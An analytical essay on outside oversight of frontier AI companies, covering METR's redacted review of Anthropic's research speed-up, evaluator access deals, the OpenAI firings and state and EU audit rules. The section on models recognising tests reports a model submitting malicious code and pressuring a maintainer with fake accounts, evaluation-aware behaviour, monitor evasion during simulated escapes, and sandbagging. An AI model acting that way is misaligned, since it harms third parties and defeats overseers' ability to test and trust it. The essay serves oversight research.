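1. Progress in AI comes from better methods and from more training compute. Call their usual yearly contributions m and c. If c stays the same and the total doubles, methods must improve k times as fast as before, where k × m + c = 2 × (m + c), so k = 2 + c/m. If the two used to contribute equally, k is 3. If methods contributed twice as much as compute, k is 2.5.
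2. Better methods come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of their product. With no faster growth in computing power, researchers therefore have to get k² times as much done.

Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 for k to allow for uncertainty, which gives 4 to 9 times as much work. She raised this to roughly 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use them up. That is close to the 12 from the polls, but the match only weakly supports either number. The calculation assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, and METR's 2025 trial had shown that programmers can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

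### The evidence Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of how fast the company's methods were improving, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, singled out METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers cannot check that finding because Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. They also cannot see METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI.

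Anthropic said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and admitted that the redactions made them harder to check. His argument has some force, because if AI research is moving dangerously fast, publishing one company's best methods could speed it up further. But readers have only Anthropic's and METR's descriptions of what was removed. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning, and wrote that the public had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

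How much to trust that judgment depends partly on whether METR wanted this result, which it appears not to have expected. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration, since the companies had been describing one for some time. Anthropic had conflicting interests. It was about to sell shares to the public, so it could gain from appearing to progress quickly, but its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down.

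A second team could settle some of the doubt by analysing the same private data without seeing METR's answer. This would take about eleven more weeks and let more outsiders see Anthropic's secrets. Brundage and colleagues suggest a less demanding arrangement, in which the public gets a redacted report while the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator get the full one. Mowshowitz supported a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wanted legislators to see the unredacted report. Either approach would give the full report to people with some power to act, though they might not be able to judge the statistics.

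### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one. In the public version, which covered the period to 15 July, Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

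METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the public version's "less than two". The public wording may have been literally true, but the gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny next to the uncertainty in any such estimate, and the public version left out Anthropic's view that the speed-up might already have passed two. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. This correction did not overturn the report's main safety claim. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed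 Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The factor of two mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In Cotra's summary, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI. Cotra thought METR's report showed that the company had crossed this threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but METR used a different baseline, March 2024 to October 2025, and thought this might have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. Twice the rate in that period may therefore be less than the policy's threshold requires.

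In early November Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. METR's review cannot have been the only cause of the change, because Anthropic made the first statement before METR published.

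### Evaluators inside the companies

A study that lasts eleven weeks cannot check what happens after it ends. By July 2026, the research groups METR and Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

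Both companies have since agreed to more lasting arrangements. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

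Anthropic's arrangement gives one organisation, METR, a broad view, but nobody else has the same access if METR misses something or loses its independence. OpenAI's arrangement brings in four teams with different skills, but a problem outside all four scopes may go unexamined. Brundage and colleagues would deal with this by making a lead auditor responsible for the whole audit, with specialists working under it. METR is involved in both arrangements, which suggests that few organisations can do the work.

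Much depends on how the companies interpret the terms. A "narrow" redaction could remove a few numbers or, as in METR's November report, most of the best evidence. Delay also matters more as research speeds up. If a company improves its models twice as fast as before, a six-month delay covers as much progress as a full year once did, and the finding may describe a model that staff no longer use.

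Anthropic compared its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers and the bank cannot remove them, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees are willing to tell them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. OpenAI said the dismissals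 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

These accounts conflict on the motive, but both could be right about some of the facts. Someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it material that company policy protects, and a company can enforce a real policy more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. An outsider would need to see the messages, the policy and how OpenAI had treated similar cases to decide between the two accounts.

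The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. METR's study of Anthropic relied on about 15 interviews, and employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less. OpenAI could reduce the uncertainty with a written rule on what staff may tell each evaluator and through which channel. Brundage and colleagues also propose protected channels for employees who think their company is withholding something. These would make problems easier to report, but a company would still need rules against leaking models or customer data.

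### Models that recognise a test

MYCIN applied the same rules whether a case came from a hospital ward or a researcher's file. The bomb detector in the FAA's blind tests could not distinguish a test from ordinary use either. A frontier model, however, processes the whole scenario, which may contain signs of a test, such as an oddly tidy set of files or a password left in a convenient place. If the model behaves better when it detects such signs, the result overstates how safely it will behave in ordinary use.

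In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Suppose that testers run 1,000 scenarios and the model does nothing harmful in any of them. The upper end of the 95% interval for its rate of harmful behaviour is about 0.4%. If the model considered that it might be in an evaluation in 960 of those scenarios, and only the other 40 are evidence of how it behaves in real use, the upper end rises to about 9%.

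This is a worst case, because a model that considers the possibility of a test may still think the situation is real, or may behave the same way regardless. The institute has evidence of the second possibility. In July 2026 an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks, although the model may not have believed this. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the lower rate could reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

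Testers have relied heavily on the reasoning that models write out before they act, since it can reveal both a harmful plan and a suspicion of being tested. The institute found that this reasoning was becoming less dependable, because frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without it and can better control what it shows when asked to. The institute also told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures while a second program monitored them. When the monitor saw only their actions, recent models got past it more often. The institute said that other methods could not yet fully replace visible reasoning.

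One alternative is to examine records of ordinary use, much as Digital learned about R1's faults from its factories. Only the company has those records, so an evaluator would need inside access. Rare behaviour would still be hard to measure this way, just as screening a million passengers' bags provided almost no evidence of how well a detector found bombs. Brundage and colleagues propose that second-level auditors use access to a model's internals to check for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

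### What the law requires

Apart from any contract, a company's duty to let outsiders check its claims depends on where it operates.

| Rules | Main duties | Outside check |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | No compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | No compulsory audit |
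| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 | Voluntary commitments that help a company show it complies with the EU's AI Act | Independent evaluation of models that pose systemic risks, with exceptions |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both this law and California's require companies to publish how they intend to manage risks. Outsiders can then check whether a company does what it promised, but only where they can see its conduct.

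Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. They will take place every year from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The audits' value will depend on the same details that weakened New York City's audits of hiring software, including the criterion auditors apply and the evidence they may see. If auditors check only whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself, a company with weak promises could pass more easily than one with ambitious promises.

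The timetable for compulsory audits may also be too slow. Lifland and colleagues shortened their forecasts after METR's report and now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. If they are right, the first compulsory audits would come after the change that METR was trying to measure.

The EU code relies on evaluations of each model instead of a yearly audit of the company. A company that signs it agrees to have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks, in addition to its own tests. It can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the code's risk assessment. It can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and failed to find qualified ones, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty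 when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can do this work at present, so companies may find this second exception easy to meet.
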